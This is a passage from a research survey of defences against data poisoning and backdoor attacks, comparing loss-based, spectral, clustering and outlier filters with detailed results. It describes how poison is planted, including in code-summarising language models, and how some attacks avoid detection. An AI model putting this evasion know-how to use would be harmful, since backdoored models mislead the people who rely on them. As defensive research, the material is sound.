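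The equivalence assumes that the defender knows the class of permitted triggers, for example all changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The defender need not know which trigger the attacker chose, but the guarantee does not cover triggers outside the class, such as a pair of sunglasses on a face, which can change pixels by more than 0.3. The theorems also require enough data for training performance to predict performance on new data, even under the worst permitted trigger. Nobody has established in general how to meet this requirement for deep networks. Manoj and Blum leave open how well adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning.

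### Which examples the network learns first

A network that eventually fits every training example fits some sooner than others, so the loss early in training may separate poisoned from clean examples even if the final loss is zero for both. Researchers have built filters on this idea, but they disagree about whether poisoned examples have higher or lower early losses than clean ones.

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) extends TRIM's loop to any model by keeping examples with low loss instead of small residuals. When the model is a network, Shen and Sanghavi stop the first rounds of training early, before it memorizes the bad examples. They prove that if enough of the data is clean, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error caused by noise. The proof covers only generalized linear models,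 which include linear regression, and only corrupted outputs.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. When 30% of the images in each class were mislabelled as one particular other class, ordinary training reached 73.5% accuracy on new images. The filter raised this to 87.1%, close to the 90.7% achieved by training on only the correctly labelled images.

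For the backdoor test, Shen and Sanghavi put a small X or L on about 250 images from one class, 0.5% of the data, and gave them the label of another. The filter cut the attack success rate from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%, and accuracy on clean images stayed near 90%. The filter did poorly without early stopping. It also discarded 2% of the data, about 1,000 images, so at least three quarters of the discarded images were clean.

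Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found the opposite pattern when they applied nine backdoor attacks to CIFAR-10, each with 10% poison. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. They argue that an attacker would find this hard to avoid, because a trigger that always appears with the same label is easy to learn, and an attack with a trigger that was hard to learn would need more poison.

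Simply flagging the images with the lowest loss is not accurate enough, because after 20 passes through the data many clean images also have a low loss. Li and colleagues flagged the 1% of images with the lowest loss in three datasets that contained 10% poison from a simple attack with a fixed visible patch. Of the flagged images, 26% were poisoned in CIFAR-10, 89% in a traffic sign dataset and 21% in a subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Random flagging would have given 10%.

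They raised the precision to 100% on all three by changing the training procedure. Whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, the algorithm reverses the training step for that example to push the loss back up. The loss on clean examples then stays near 0.5, but the loss on poisoned examples falls so fast that many of them end up well below that level.

Removing the flagged 1% would leave nine tenths of the poison in place. When Li and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 network without those images, the attack still succeeded every time. Even after they removed the 20% of images with the lowest loss, twice the amount of poison, it succeeded 11% of the time. They therefore used the flagged images to undo the backdoor. In the last phase of training, the algorithm increases the loss on these images while still reducing it on the rest, which breaks the link between trigger and label.

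Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this cut the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. The highest remaining rate was 29.8%, for an attack whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features. Average accuracy on clean images was 84.8%, slightly higher than without the defence but below the 89.1% from training on unpoisoned data. The method still worked reasonably well when half the data was poisoned.

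### High loss or low loss?

Li and colleagues point out that Shen and Sanghavi tested only simple attacks with a fixed patch. That can't be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues found that a fixed-patch attack was among those the network learned fastest.

The amount of poison is a more likely reason. Shen and Sanghavi used about 250 poisoned images, while Li and colleagues used 5,000. When Li and colleagues tested the fixed-patch attack at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on the poison fell faster at the higher rates. A trigger that appears in thousands of images is one of the most common patterns in the data, so the network learns it early. If it appears in only a few hundred, each poisoned image may look more like an isolated mistake. However, Li and colleagues' defence still worked at 1%, cutting the success rates of six attacks to between 0% and 13%. The two experiments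 also differed in the network and in how the images were altered, so we can't tell from them where the pattern reverses.

High early loss is therefore a reasonable sign of wrong labels and some sparse backdoors, while low early loss is a better sign of a strong trigger that appears often. If the network learns the backdoor first, a defender who keeps the low-loss examples would preserve the poison and discard difficult clean examples, raising the poisoning rate.

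Targeted clean-label attacks may show neither sign. Yang and colleagues examined 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images meant to change how a network classified one test image. When the network was trained from scratch, the attack succeeded because of only about 8% of them, and the rest could stay in the training set without causing it. At different stages of training, the effective images lay among the examples of either class or at the border between the two, which helps explain why the loss filter mentioned earlier missed so many.

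None of these experiments included an attacker who adapted the poison to the loss filter. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to keep the poison's loss high, but they knew of no way to do so without controlling the training procedure. They argue that effective triggers are easy to learn, which gives some reason to think this would be difficult. A filter that keeps low-loss examples may be easier to attack, since adding more poison seems to lower the poison's early loss.

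### The clean examples a filter removes

A high-loss filter also removes rare clean examples that a flexible model may need. Manoj and Blum describe experiments by Feldman and Zhang that support a "long tail" theory of memorization. According to this theory, unusual cases make up a large part of real data, so a model has to memorize rare examples to predict well.

Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have one of 1,000 rare conditions, each of which affects one patient in 5,000. A training set of 5,000 records will contain exactly one record for about 368 of these conditions. A filter may mistake each of those records for an error because no other record resembles it. Together, these 368 conditions affect 7.4% of future patients. A model that memorizes the lone records has a chance of treating those patients correctly, but if the filter removes them, the model has no examples of those conditions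 to learn from.

Memorizing a single wrong record also does harm, but mainly to the few patients who resemble it. Keeping unusual records helps a straight line less, because it cannot fit one without changing its predictions for everyone else. Flexible models can fit such records without this side effect, so the assumption that clean outliers have little effect on the model becomes less plausible as capacity grows.

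Shen and Sanghavi's results allow a rough estimate of this harm. They trained a small network on about 3,000 handwritten digits, some with random wrong labels, and varied the share of images their filter kept. They also trained the network on only the correctly labelled images, which are in effect a random sample of clean data.

| Training data | Approximate number of images | Test accuracy (%) |
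|---|---|---|
| Random clean images | 900 | 91.4 |
| Random clean images | 1,500 | 92.1 |
| Random clean images | 2,700 | 93.2 |
| All images, 10% with wrong labels | 3,000 | 92.5 |
| Same images, lowest-loss 85% | 2,550 | 92.4 |
| Same images, lowest-loss 80% | 2,400 | 91.5 |
| Same images, lowest-loss 75% | 2,250 | 90.3 |

The network did worse with 2,250 images chosen for their low loss than with 900 chosen at random. The filtered set may still have contained a few wrong labels, but accuracy fell as the filter became stricter, which suggests that the main problem was the removal of unusual clean digits. At this level of label noise, no filter setting did better than leaving the wrong labels in.

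Overestimating the amount of bad data can therefore reduce accuracy more than one would expect from the number of discarded examples. With 70% wrong labels, accuracy was 80.9% without the filter. It rose to 84.5% when the filter discarded five percentage points too much data, but fell to 68.0% when it discarded 15 points too much.

Removing memorized examples from a trained network involves a similar trade-off. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes evidence that switching off the neurons associated with memorization stops a network from reproducing wrong labels. According to the survey, however, these neurons are hard to identify, and switching them off may also harm predictions on new data.

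Acting on low-loss examples seems to reduce accuracy less. When Li and colleagues applied their method to unpoisoned data, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.5 on traffic signs and 1.6 on the ImageNet subset. The method unlearns 1% of the clean images, but these are among the easiest to learn, and the remaining data probably contain many like them.

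## Looking for outliers in a network's internal representations

A network that fits every training example leaves no large errors for a filter to find, but the poisoned examples may still stand out inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's representation at that layer. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to more abstract features. The final layer is a linear classifier that uses the representation from the layer before it.

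Suppose a network has learned to label planes as birds whenever one particular pixel is grey. The other 1,023 pixels in a small photograph still look like a plane, so by the final layer the grey pixel's effect must be large enough to change the predicted class. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) reasoned in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training amplifies any trigger that helps to predict the label. A defender could therefore train a network on the suspect data, poison included, and then look for outliers among the network's representations of that data.

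### Spectral signatures

The filter by Tran and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. Group the training examples by their recorded label, and compute each example's representation at one of the later layers.
3. Within each group, subtract the group's average from every representation.
4. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most (the top singular vector).
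5. Score each example by the squared length of its centred representation along that direction.
6. Remove the highest scorers from each group, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

After the grouping, the mislabelled planes form a small second population among the birds. Steps 3 to 6 then amount to one round of the covariance filter described earlier, applied to representations instead of raw data.

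The filter works if the two populations are far enough apart. Let ε be the poisoned share of one label group, D the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and σ² the largest variance of either population in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that if

D² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

some cutoff along the top direction catches more than a share 1 − ε of the poison and removes less than a share ε of the clean examples.

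The proof starts with the same excess variance that the covariance filter uses, ε(1 − ε)D². Under the condition, this is so much larger than the variance within either population that the top direction must point roughly from one average to the other. The squared distance between the averages along this direction is at least two thirds of D², so they are at least 2σ/√ε apart. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction ε of each population lies more than σ/√ε from its own average along this direction, so the two populations hardly overlap there.

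The required distance is about 8 standard deviations with 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, and about 25 with only 50 poisoned images. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so the filter may work at shorter distances, but the required distance still depends on ε.

The filter was tested on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Each attack added a small mark to 250 or 500 images of one class and labelled them as another. In the 16 main runs, the network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and almost 100% of marked test images before filtering. The filter removed all the poison in nine runs and left between 1 and 57 poisoned images in the others. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poison. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92% to 93%.

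Most of the poison that the filter missed came from weaker backdoors. In the full set of runs with the same type of network, attacks that succeeded at least 97% of the time each left at most four poisoned images after filtering, whereas the weakest attack, which succeeded 74% of the time, left 57. A network that relies less on a trigger presumably amplifies it less. Those 57 images were not enough to restore the backdoor.

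Other measurements support the idea of amplification. Adding marked cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value of the representations from 1,017 to 1,884, but the second largest only from 892 to 1,031. The same procedure on raw pixels found no usable signal. The length of the representations alone only partly separated the two populations. Tran and colleagues also tried robust training methods from the same family as Sever, the gradient filter, but these did not reliably detect the poison. One likely reason is that a network that fits the poisoned examples has almost no gradient left on them.

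The filter depends on clean examples of a class being alike, so Tran and colleagues also tested it on a more varied class, made by merging cats and dogs into pets. In 16 further runs, the filter never left more than six poisoned images. Cats and dogs are still fairly similar, though, so a class that mixed ships with frogs would be a harder test.

### Rare poison and uneven clean data

A backdoor can work with too few poisoned images for spectral signatures to detect. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) showed this in *SPECTRE*, using CIFAR-10 and a one-pixel trigger. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 63% of the time with 125 poisoned images. With 64 to 256, filtering by spectral signatures made the attack more successful, because the filter removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. With 512 or more, it removed the backdoor completely. Tran and colleagues' defence mostly succeeded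 against 250 poisoned images, so the number needed for detection evidently depends on the network and the trigger.

The filter can miss poison because clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 100 in direction A and 1 in direction B, and that the poison makes up 5% of the group and lies 8 units from the clean mean in direction B. The poison raises the variance in B to only about 4. The filter therefore searches for outliers along A, the direction with the highest variance, where the poisoned examples don't stand out, and it removes clean examples instead. Less poison adds less variance, so its direction ranks even lower by variance.

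As with raw data, a defender who knew the clean covariance could first rescale the representations so that the clean data had a variance of 1 in every direction, a step known as whitening. Direction B would then have a variance of 4 and A a variance of 1, so the filter would correctly select B. This requires the clean covariance, because rescaling with the covariance of all the data, including the poison, would give every direction a variance of exactly 1, and none would stand out.

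SPECTRE therefore estimates the mean and covariance with a robust method from the research on covariance filters. The representations in these experiments have 4,096 dimensions, so with 5% poison the d²/ε² rule given earlier requires about 7 billion examples. Each class has only 5,000, so Hayase and colleagues first reduce the data to the few directions with the most variance. They can lose the direction that contains the poison if they keep too few, but the estimate becomes unreliable if they keep too many. In one of their tests, 60 directions was already too many, so they use a separate algorithm to choose the number.

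SPECTRE's last step is a new score, computed after whitening, that gives more weight to the directions with more variance. It falls between two simpler scores. An example's squared length in all remaining directions dilutes a signal that lies in one direction, while its squared length along only the top direction misses part of a signal spread over several. An attacker can spread the signal by dividing the poison among several triggers. With 500 poisoned images, the original filter removed 94% of the poison from a one-trigger attack but missed most of it from a two-trigger attack, which succeeded 91% of the time.

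The table shows how many poisoned images remained with each score, after removing 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Left, all directions equally | Left, SPECTRE's score | Left, top direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two triggers | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three triggers | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

In the one-pixel test, SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every amount of poison, including the amounts at which spectral signatures had made matters worse. It still needs an estimate of the amount of poison. The defender must also first identify the class the attacker targeted, and Hayase and colleagues provide another algorithm for this.

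### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for groups instead of a direction. The method takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces their dimensions and clusters the examples under each label separately. If a class appears to contain two distinct groups, the defender removes the suspicious one. The defender does not have to guess ε because the amount removed depends on the data, and nothing is removed from a class that forms a single group.

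This is an advantage when nobody has poisoned the data. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran the filters on clean CIFAR-10 images. Activation clustering removed none of the images, and SPECTRE removed 1.5%. Spectral signatures removed 15%, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

Activation clustering was the least dependable filter on poisoned data. Qi and colleagues compared the filters on six published attacks, each with 150 poisoned images. The table gives each filter's recall in percent, averaged over three runs.

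| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Faint overlay on the whole image | 53.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Trigger that varies by image (ISSBA) | 63.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Trigger that varies by image (Dynamic) | 87.8 | 30.6 | 99.8 |
| Clean-label | 94.4 | 33.3 | 100.0 |
| Trigger that works on one source class | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 |

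The values near 33% probably mean that activation clustering caught nearly all the poisoned data in one run and none in the other two, since a method that removes a whole cluster tends to succeed or fail completely. The attack success rates after retraining fit this reading. For the clean-label attack, for example, the rate fell from 93.6% to 62.2%, about two thirds of its original value.

SPECTRE had the highest recall and discarded the fewest clean images, about 0.2% compared with more than 4% for spectral signatures. After it filtered the data, none of the six attacks succeeded more than 7.7% of the time.

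A defender cannot judge from recall alone whether the backdoor is gone. Spectral signatures caught about 63% of the poison in both the ISSBA attack and the attack on one source class, which left around 55 poisoned images in each case. After retraining, the ISSBA attack succeeded 1.1% of the time, while the attack on one source class succeeded 96.4% of the time.

### Poison that does not stand out

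All of these filters depend on poisoned and clean examples of a class having visibly different representations, a property that Qi and colleagues call latent separability. An attacker can reduce this difference or prevent it.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used poisoned images that look like ordinary members of the target class, have the correct label and don't contain the trigger. But the network's representations of them resemble those of triggered images from another class, so the trigger works when the attacker first shows it later. Across ten pairs of ImageNet classes, accuracy on triggered images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed above 98%.

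Saha and colleagues then tried spectral signatures. Each target class had 800 clean and 100 poisoned images. They applied the filter to the class they knew was poisoned and allowed it to remove 135 images. It found no poisoned images for eight of the ten pairs, and found 8 and 55 for the other two. Picking 135 of the 900 images at random would have caught about 15, so the filter did worse than chance for nine of the ten pairs. The direction of greatest variance must have reflected differences among the clean images, with the poisoned ones near the middle.

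This is weaker evidence against amplification than it appears. The filter test seems to use the set-up of the main experiments, in which the defender took a network already trained on other images and retrained only its final layer. In that set-up, the earlier layers, which produce the representations, were not trained on the poison, so they could not have learned to amplify it. When the defender retrained three layers instead of one, the attack became less effective, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 50% to 65%. Many practitioners do reuse networks in this way, though, and the filter offers them little protection against such an attack.

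Qi and colleagues removed this limitation with two attacks in which the attacker controls only part of the data. Both are designed to keep the representations of poisoned and clean images together, even when the defender trains the whole network from scratch on the poisoned data. With 150 images carrying the attacker's label, spectral signatures caught 13% of them in one attack and 10% in the other. Activation clustering caught none. SPECTRE, which had caught at least 96% in each of the six ordinary attacks, caught 7% and 0%. After filtering and retraining, the attacks still succeeded between 62% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the filter.

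Separation is therefore common but not inevitable, though avoiding it has drawbacks for the attacker. One of the two attacks succeeded only 76.5% of the time even without a defence. Both became considerably easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000, because the network then still learned a strong signal for the trigger.

The network's representations of poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat. Qi and colleagues found this difference by fitting the best linear boundary between the two groups, using the true labels of which images were poisoned. A defender would have to find that boundary without those labels.

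### Images and captions from the web

The strongest results in favour of outlier filtering come from a setting without class labels. CLIP trains a network on images paired with captions, so that each image's representation lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. The training data usually come from the open web. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on a collection of 2.3 million such pairs. Poisoning 0.01% of them, or about 230, was enough for an attack success rate of 100%.

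Spectral signatures and SPECTRE need class labels to form groups, so they do not apply directly. Huang and colleagues use random batches instead. They train CLIP on the suspect data and, within each batch of 2,048 image-text pairs, measure the distance d from each image's representation to its 16th-nearest neighbour. One score is d itself. Another, the simplified local outlier factor, is the average of d(image)/d(neighbour) over the 16 nearest neighbours. It is high when an image lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

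All the poisoned images share a trigger, so they form a tight cluster far from everything else. A nearest-neighbour filter applied to the full dataset would miss them, just as it missed clustered poison in the spam experiments by Koh and colleagues. But at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a random batch contains only 0.2 poisoned images on average, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are nearly always clean and far away. Rare poison is therefore easier to detect this way, even though spectral signatures tend to miss it.

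Rarity alone can't explain why the poisoned images stand out. At 5% poison, an average batch contains about 100 of them, yet the distance score still ranked them above clean images almost perfectly. The poisoned cluster was probably also looser than the clean regions. At 10%, the local outlier factor became unreliable, but comparing each image with its 256th neighbour instead of its 16th restored its accuracy. Huang and colleagues consider such high rates unrealistic for web data, and cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a large collection costs about $10, while poisoning 0.1% costs about $10,000.

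Accuracy here is the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. With a ResNet-50 image network, the local outlier factor reached at least 97% against all ten attacks and above 99% against most. The low-loss test from *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reached 28% against a simple patch, worse than guessing. In CLIP training, an example's loss depends partly on which other examples are in the batch, so it is a noisy indicator of poisoning.

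Even an excellent ranking gives low precision when poison is this rare. For the patch attack at a 0.01% poisoning rate, catching 95% of the poison also flags 0.25% of the clean images. That is about 5,750 clean images flagged along with 219 poisoned ones, a precision of less than 4%.

Discarding clean pairs did little harm in this dataset. Huang and colleagues removed the top 10% of outliers, or about 230,000 pairs, and retrained. The success rate fell to 0.6% or less for seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15% for the other two. Accuracy on clean images changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 percentage points. Many of the outliers were useless anyway, such as placeholder pictures shown when an image is no longer available, still paired with the original caption. However, clean accuracy was only about 17% to begin with, and it was measured on ImageNet's classes, so the test could easily miss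 harm to rarer subjects.

The highest-scoring images also included 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with the same caption. Nobody seems to have planted them as an attack, but a pattern the researchers reconstructed from the trained network worked as a trigger in 92% of test images.

Results were less consistent when the image network was a vision transformer. Against the clean-label attack, the local outlier factor reached only 71%, although that attack succeeded just 19% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any network on what remains. Scoring the collection takes about 15 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, but training the first CLIP model takes around 100 processor-hours.

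Huang and colleagues tested one attacker who knew about the filter and controlled the training procedure. The attacker added a loss term that penalized high outlier scores for poisoned images, but detection rose from 99.86% to 100%. The researchers argue that evading the filter would require making the poison look normal in every possible random batch, which is computationally infeasible.

The test is not very reassuring, because an evasion attempt that makes its own poison easier to detect is probably a poor one. They also did not test the more realistic attacker, who cannot change the training procedure but can choose poisoned images whose representations do not form an isolated cluster. The attacks by Qi and colleagues worked under that restriction, though on small labelled datasets and against other filters. It is still unknown whether similar attacks would work on CLIP at such low poisoning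 rates.

### Tuning the filter for code models

Some failures of spectral signatures come from poor settings. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, examined models that write short descriptions of computer code. The poisoned training examples paired code containing harmless-looking changes, such as a renamed variable or a line that does nothing, with a description claiming the function was safe. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

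Earlier work on code had usually scored examples along the ten directions with the most variance and removed 1.5 times as many examples as were expected to be poisoned. Le and colleagues compared these settings with 28 combinations that varied the number of directions, the share of examples removed and the model that supplied the representations. They tested three types of trigger at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The best combination lowered the attack success rate in five of the nine cases, by 50 percentage points on average. They count six cases, but in one of those the usual settings also stopped the attack completely. The largest improvement was from 100% to 4.3%. In another case, even the best settings left the success rate at 99%.

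The number of directions mattered most when poison was rare. At 1% poison, attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average when the filter used ten or more directions and 98% when it used three or fewer. This is expected from the whitening example, since a small amount of poison adds little variance and its direction is unlikely to be among the first few. At 5% and 10%, using fewer directions worked slightly better, but the differences were well within the uncertainty of the averages.

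Ordinary properties of the code, such as its length, also influenced which examples the filter flagged. The poisoned functions it missed were longer than those it caught when it used representations from the model CodeBERT, but shorter when it used those from CodeT5.

A defender may not be able to find the settings that produced these improvements. Le and colleagues chose the best combination for each attack by measuring how often the trigger still worked after retraining, which requires knowing the trigger. Recall, which researchers often use because it takes less computation, predicted the remaining success rate poorly (a rank correlation of 0.31). The share of the remaining data that was clean predicted it better (0.76), but computing that share requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

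A defender can at least use many directions by default and switch to few if there are signs of heavy poisoning. Le and colleagues suggest one sign, a test score much higher than published results for the same task. A heavily poisoned model gets such a score if the test data is poisoned at the same rate as the training data.

None of the attacks in this comparison was designed to evade the filter. The "adaptive" triggers adapt to the surrounding code, not to the filter, and the filter generally stopped them more easily than the other two types.

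Le and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Using 50 directions instead of 10 halved the success rate of two attacks, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. The attack with a fixed trigger still succeeded every time, although more than 99.9% of the data left after filtering was clean.

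## When poison looks like an ordinary feature of the data

Every filter described so far assumes that poison differs measurably from clean data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing guarantees such a difference. A backdoor links a pattern to a label, and clean data contain many such links, such as the one between antlers and the label "deer". Unless the defender assumes something about the data or the attack, a planted link looks the same as a natural one.

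Suppose that many cats in a photograph collection wear hats. An attacker may have added the hats so that the trained model will label anything in a hat as a cat, or the owners may have dressed up their cats. If the files are identical in both cases, a filter that receives only the files must remove the same pictures in both, so it will be wrong in at least one, even with a better score or more computation.

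### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ImageNet. They pasted computer-generated hats onto varying numbers of cat pictures and kept the "cat" labels, which were still correct. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

Their other demonstration used no poison. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a classifier trained on the unaltered data predict "tennis ball". This is a weaker example than the hats, because the picture now contains a tennis ball, so the prediction is not clearly wrong. But the added ball works like a backdoor trigger, and no sensible defender would delete the tennis ball pictures from the training data.

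The argument rules out a detector that works without assumptions. It does not rule out detectors with good ones, and defenders usually know something beyond the files. They may know who supplied each picture, or that cameras do not produce the same black square in the same corner of hundreds of photographs. The covariance filters have guarantees because they assume a limit on how much clean data vary. Nobody has a comparably exact description of photographs, so defences for image classifiers rely on looser assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues point out how each can fail:

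- Filters on representations assume latent separability, which the attacks by Qi and colleagues avoid.
- Some defences assume that the trigger is small or has a certain form. A hat is neither tiny nor a fixed pattern of pixels.
- Others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model to classify clean ones. Poison with correct labels can help.
- Certified defences assume that common features are enough for good predictions, which is doubtful if a model needs rare clean examples.

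### Backdoors that nobody planted

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet for triggers and found 315, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused the model to assign the same wrong class to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. The planted trigger they compared it with covered 4.6% of the picture. In a film-review classifier, inserting the single word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

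A data filter cannot prevent such attacks, because there are no poisoned examples to remove. Tao and colleagues instead retrained the models to resist the kinds of trigger they had found, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. They consider the composition of the dataset the main cause, but think the network's design and training also contribute.

These results support Khaddaj and colleagues only in part. Tao and colleagues found their triggers by searching the trained models, and a patch found this way need not appear in any training image. Such a patch shows that trigger-like behaviour does not prove poisoning, but it does not show that the training data contain a group of examples that looks planted. The results matter more for scanners that examine finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) raises the concern that these scanners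 may mistake natural weaknesses for planted backdoors, and suggests that models with more such weaknesses may cause more false alarms.

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) comes closer to the hat example. It describes a search of existing collections, including ImageNet, for objects that often appear beside the labelled subject. Relabelling some of those photographs made the object a working trigger without any edits to the images. The new labels are wrong, however, so a defender can still look for mismatches between labels and images.

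### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues drop the older assumptions and assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square, and its support as the set of training examples that have that property.

To measure strength, they train many networks on random subsets of the data. The output function g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature, taken over networks whose training subset contained exactly k such examples but not the one under test. The margin is the network's score for the example's recorded label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength at k is

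s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is how much one more example with the feature improves the predictions for the others.

A network trained without the tested example cannot have memorized it. If the network still gives the example the attacker's label, it must have learned the trigger from other poisoned examples.

In a first experiment, researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave all of these the same label and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data. Each half usually contained between about 230 and 270 of the 500 poisoned images. Even over this narrow range, the margin on held-out poisoned images rose with the number of poisoned images in training, while the margin on clean images stayed the same.

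A working backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples. With no poisoned examples in training, the network does not give triggered inputs the attacker's label, so g(0) is low. With all p poisoned examples, the network does give them that label, so g(p) is high. Each added example therefore raises g by (g(p) − g(0))/p on average, and at least one must raise it by that much. An attacker can lower this average only by accepting a less effective backdoor or using more poisoned examples.

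But the defender measures the strength at only one point, which is halfway to p if each subset is half the data, and the strength may be low there. It was low in a test with 5% poison, because half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and the networks had already learned the trigger so well that more poison made no difference. A random poisoned image had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With subsets of 30% of the data, the figure rose to 99%. Khaddaj and colleagues found the cause by looking at how the networks handled images already known to be poisoned. A defender doesn't know which images are poisoned, and would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one worked.

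### Finding the strongest feature

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method has to compare all possible groups of examples. Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which are linear models that predict a network's margin on one example, given the subset of training examples the network was trained on. Each training example's weight describes how much its presence raises or lowers that margin. With one datamodel per image, 50,000 images require 2.5 billion weights.

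We can estimate the strength of any group from the table. Because all subsets have the same size, adding a member of the group to a subset means removing a non-member. The group's strength is therefore approximately the average weight of its members on each other's margins, minus the average weight of non-members on those margins. The strongest feature of size p is the group of p examples with the largest difference.

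Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group consists of exactly the poisoned examples if the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature of the same size. The required gap grows with the error of the datamodels and the size of the dataset. Taken literally, this condition is very hard to meet, because if any set of examples counts as a feature, then replacing one poisoned example with a clean one gives another feature that is almost exactly as strong. Khaddaj and colleagues note that only "valid" features should count, but the search has no way to identify them. The theorem is therefore better as an explanation of why the search should lead towards the poison than as a guarantee that it will find every poisoned example.

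The exact search is also NP-hard, and even a simplified version took commercial software several days. The defender therefore starts with a random group and repeatedly swaps one member for one non-member, each time choosing the swap that raises the total most, until no swap raises it. This is repeated 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Examples that often end up in the final group score highly, and the defender removes the top-scoring 10%.

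The table shows average attack success rates, in percent, for eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 1.5% to 10% poison. Inverse self-paced learning is the defence that assumes poison does not help with clean examples.

| Type of attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (4 attacks) | 83.5 | 68.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Correct labels, images altered to be harder to classify (2) | 37.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
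| Correct labels, trigger only (2) | 38.4 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 3.5 |

The new method was the only one that worked against all eight attacks. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better against six of them. It also lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy, while the new method lost 1.6 to 3.3 points. Part of that loss is unavoidable when a defender removes 10% of the data (20% in the test described above) to catch as little as 1.5% poison. None of the attacks was designed to evade the new method.

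The amount of computation required is a greater obstacle. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and training 100,000 of them took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors. That is feasible for networks trained on small photographs, but nobody could train a large language model 100,000 times to inspect its data.

### When a natural feature is stronger

If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method flags the examples with that feature and may leave the poison in place. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then make a better trigger than the planted one, so they see no reason for a defence to target the planted one.

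This reply is reasonable for a defender who wants to remove whatever an attacker could exploit most easily, but it is less helpful when somebody has planted a trigger in the data and intends to use it. The natural feature may also be valuable. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because recognition of that breed improves quickly with each additional picture. Deleting those pictures would harm the model and leave the backdoor working. CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, so a collection with many rare subjects would be a harder test of the assumption.

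### TraceGuard

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also looks for something an attack needs to work, but without training the model it is meant to protect. It filters collections of images paired with text. Its premise is that a few poisoned pairs can change a model only if their effects on training add up. To a first approximation, the total effect is the poisoning rate multiplied by the combined contributions of the patterns the poisoned pairs share. The less poison there is, the larger these contributions must be for the attack to work, as in linear regression.

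TraceGuard does not measure these contributions directly. It uses ready-made image and text networks to compute six scores that a shared pattern might affect:

- how closely an example's text resembles the texts of similar images;
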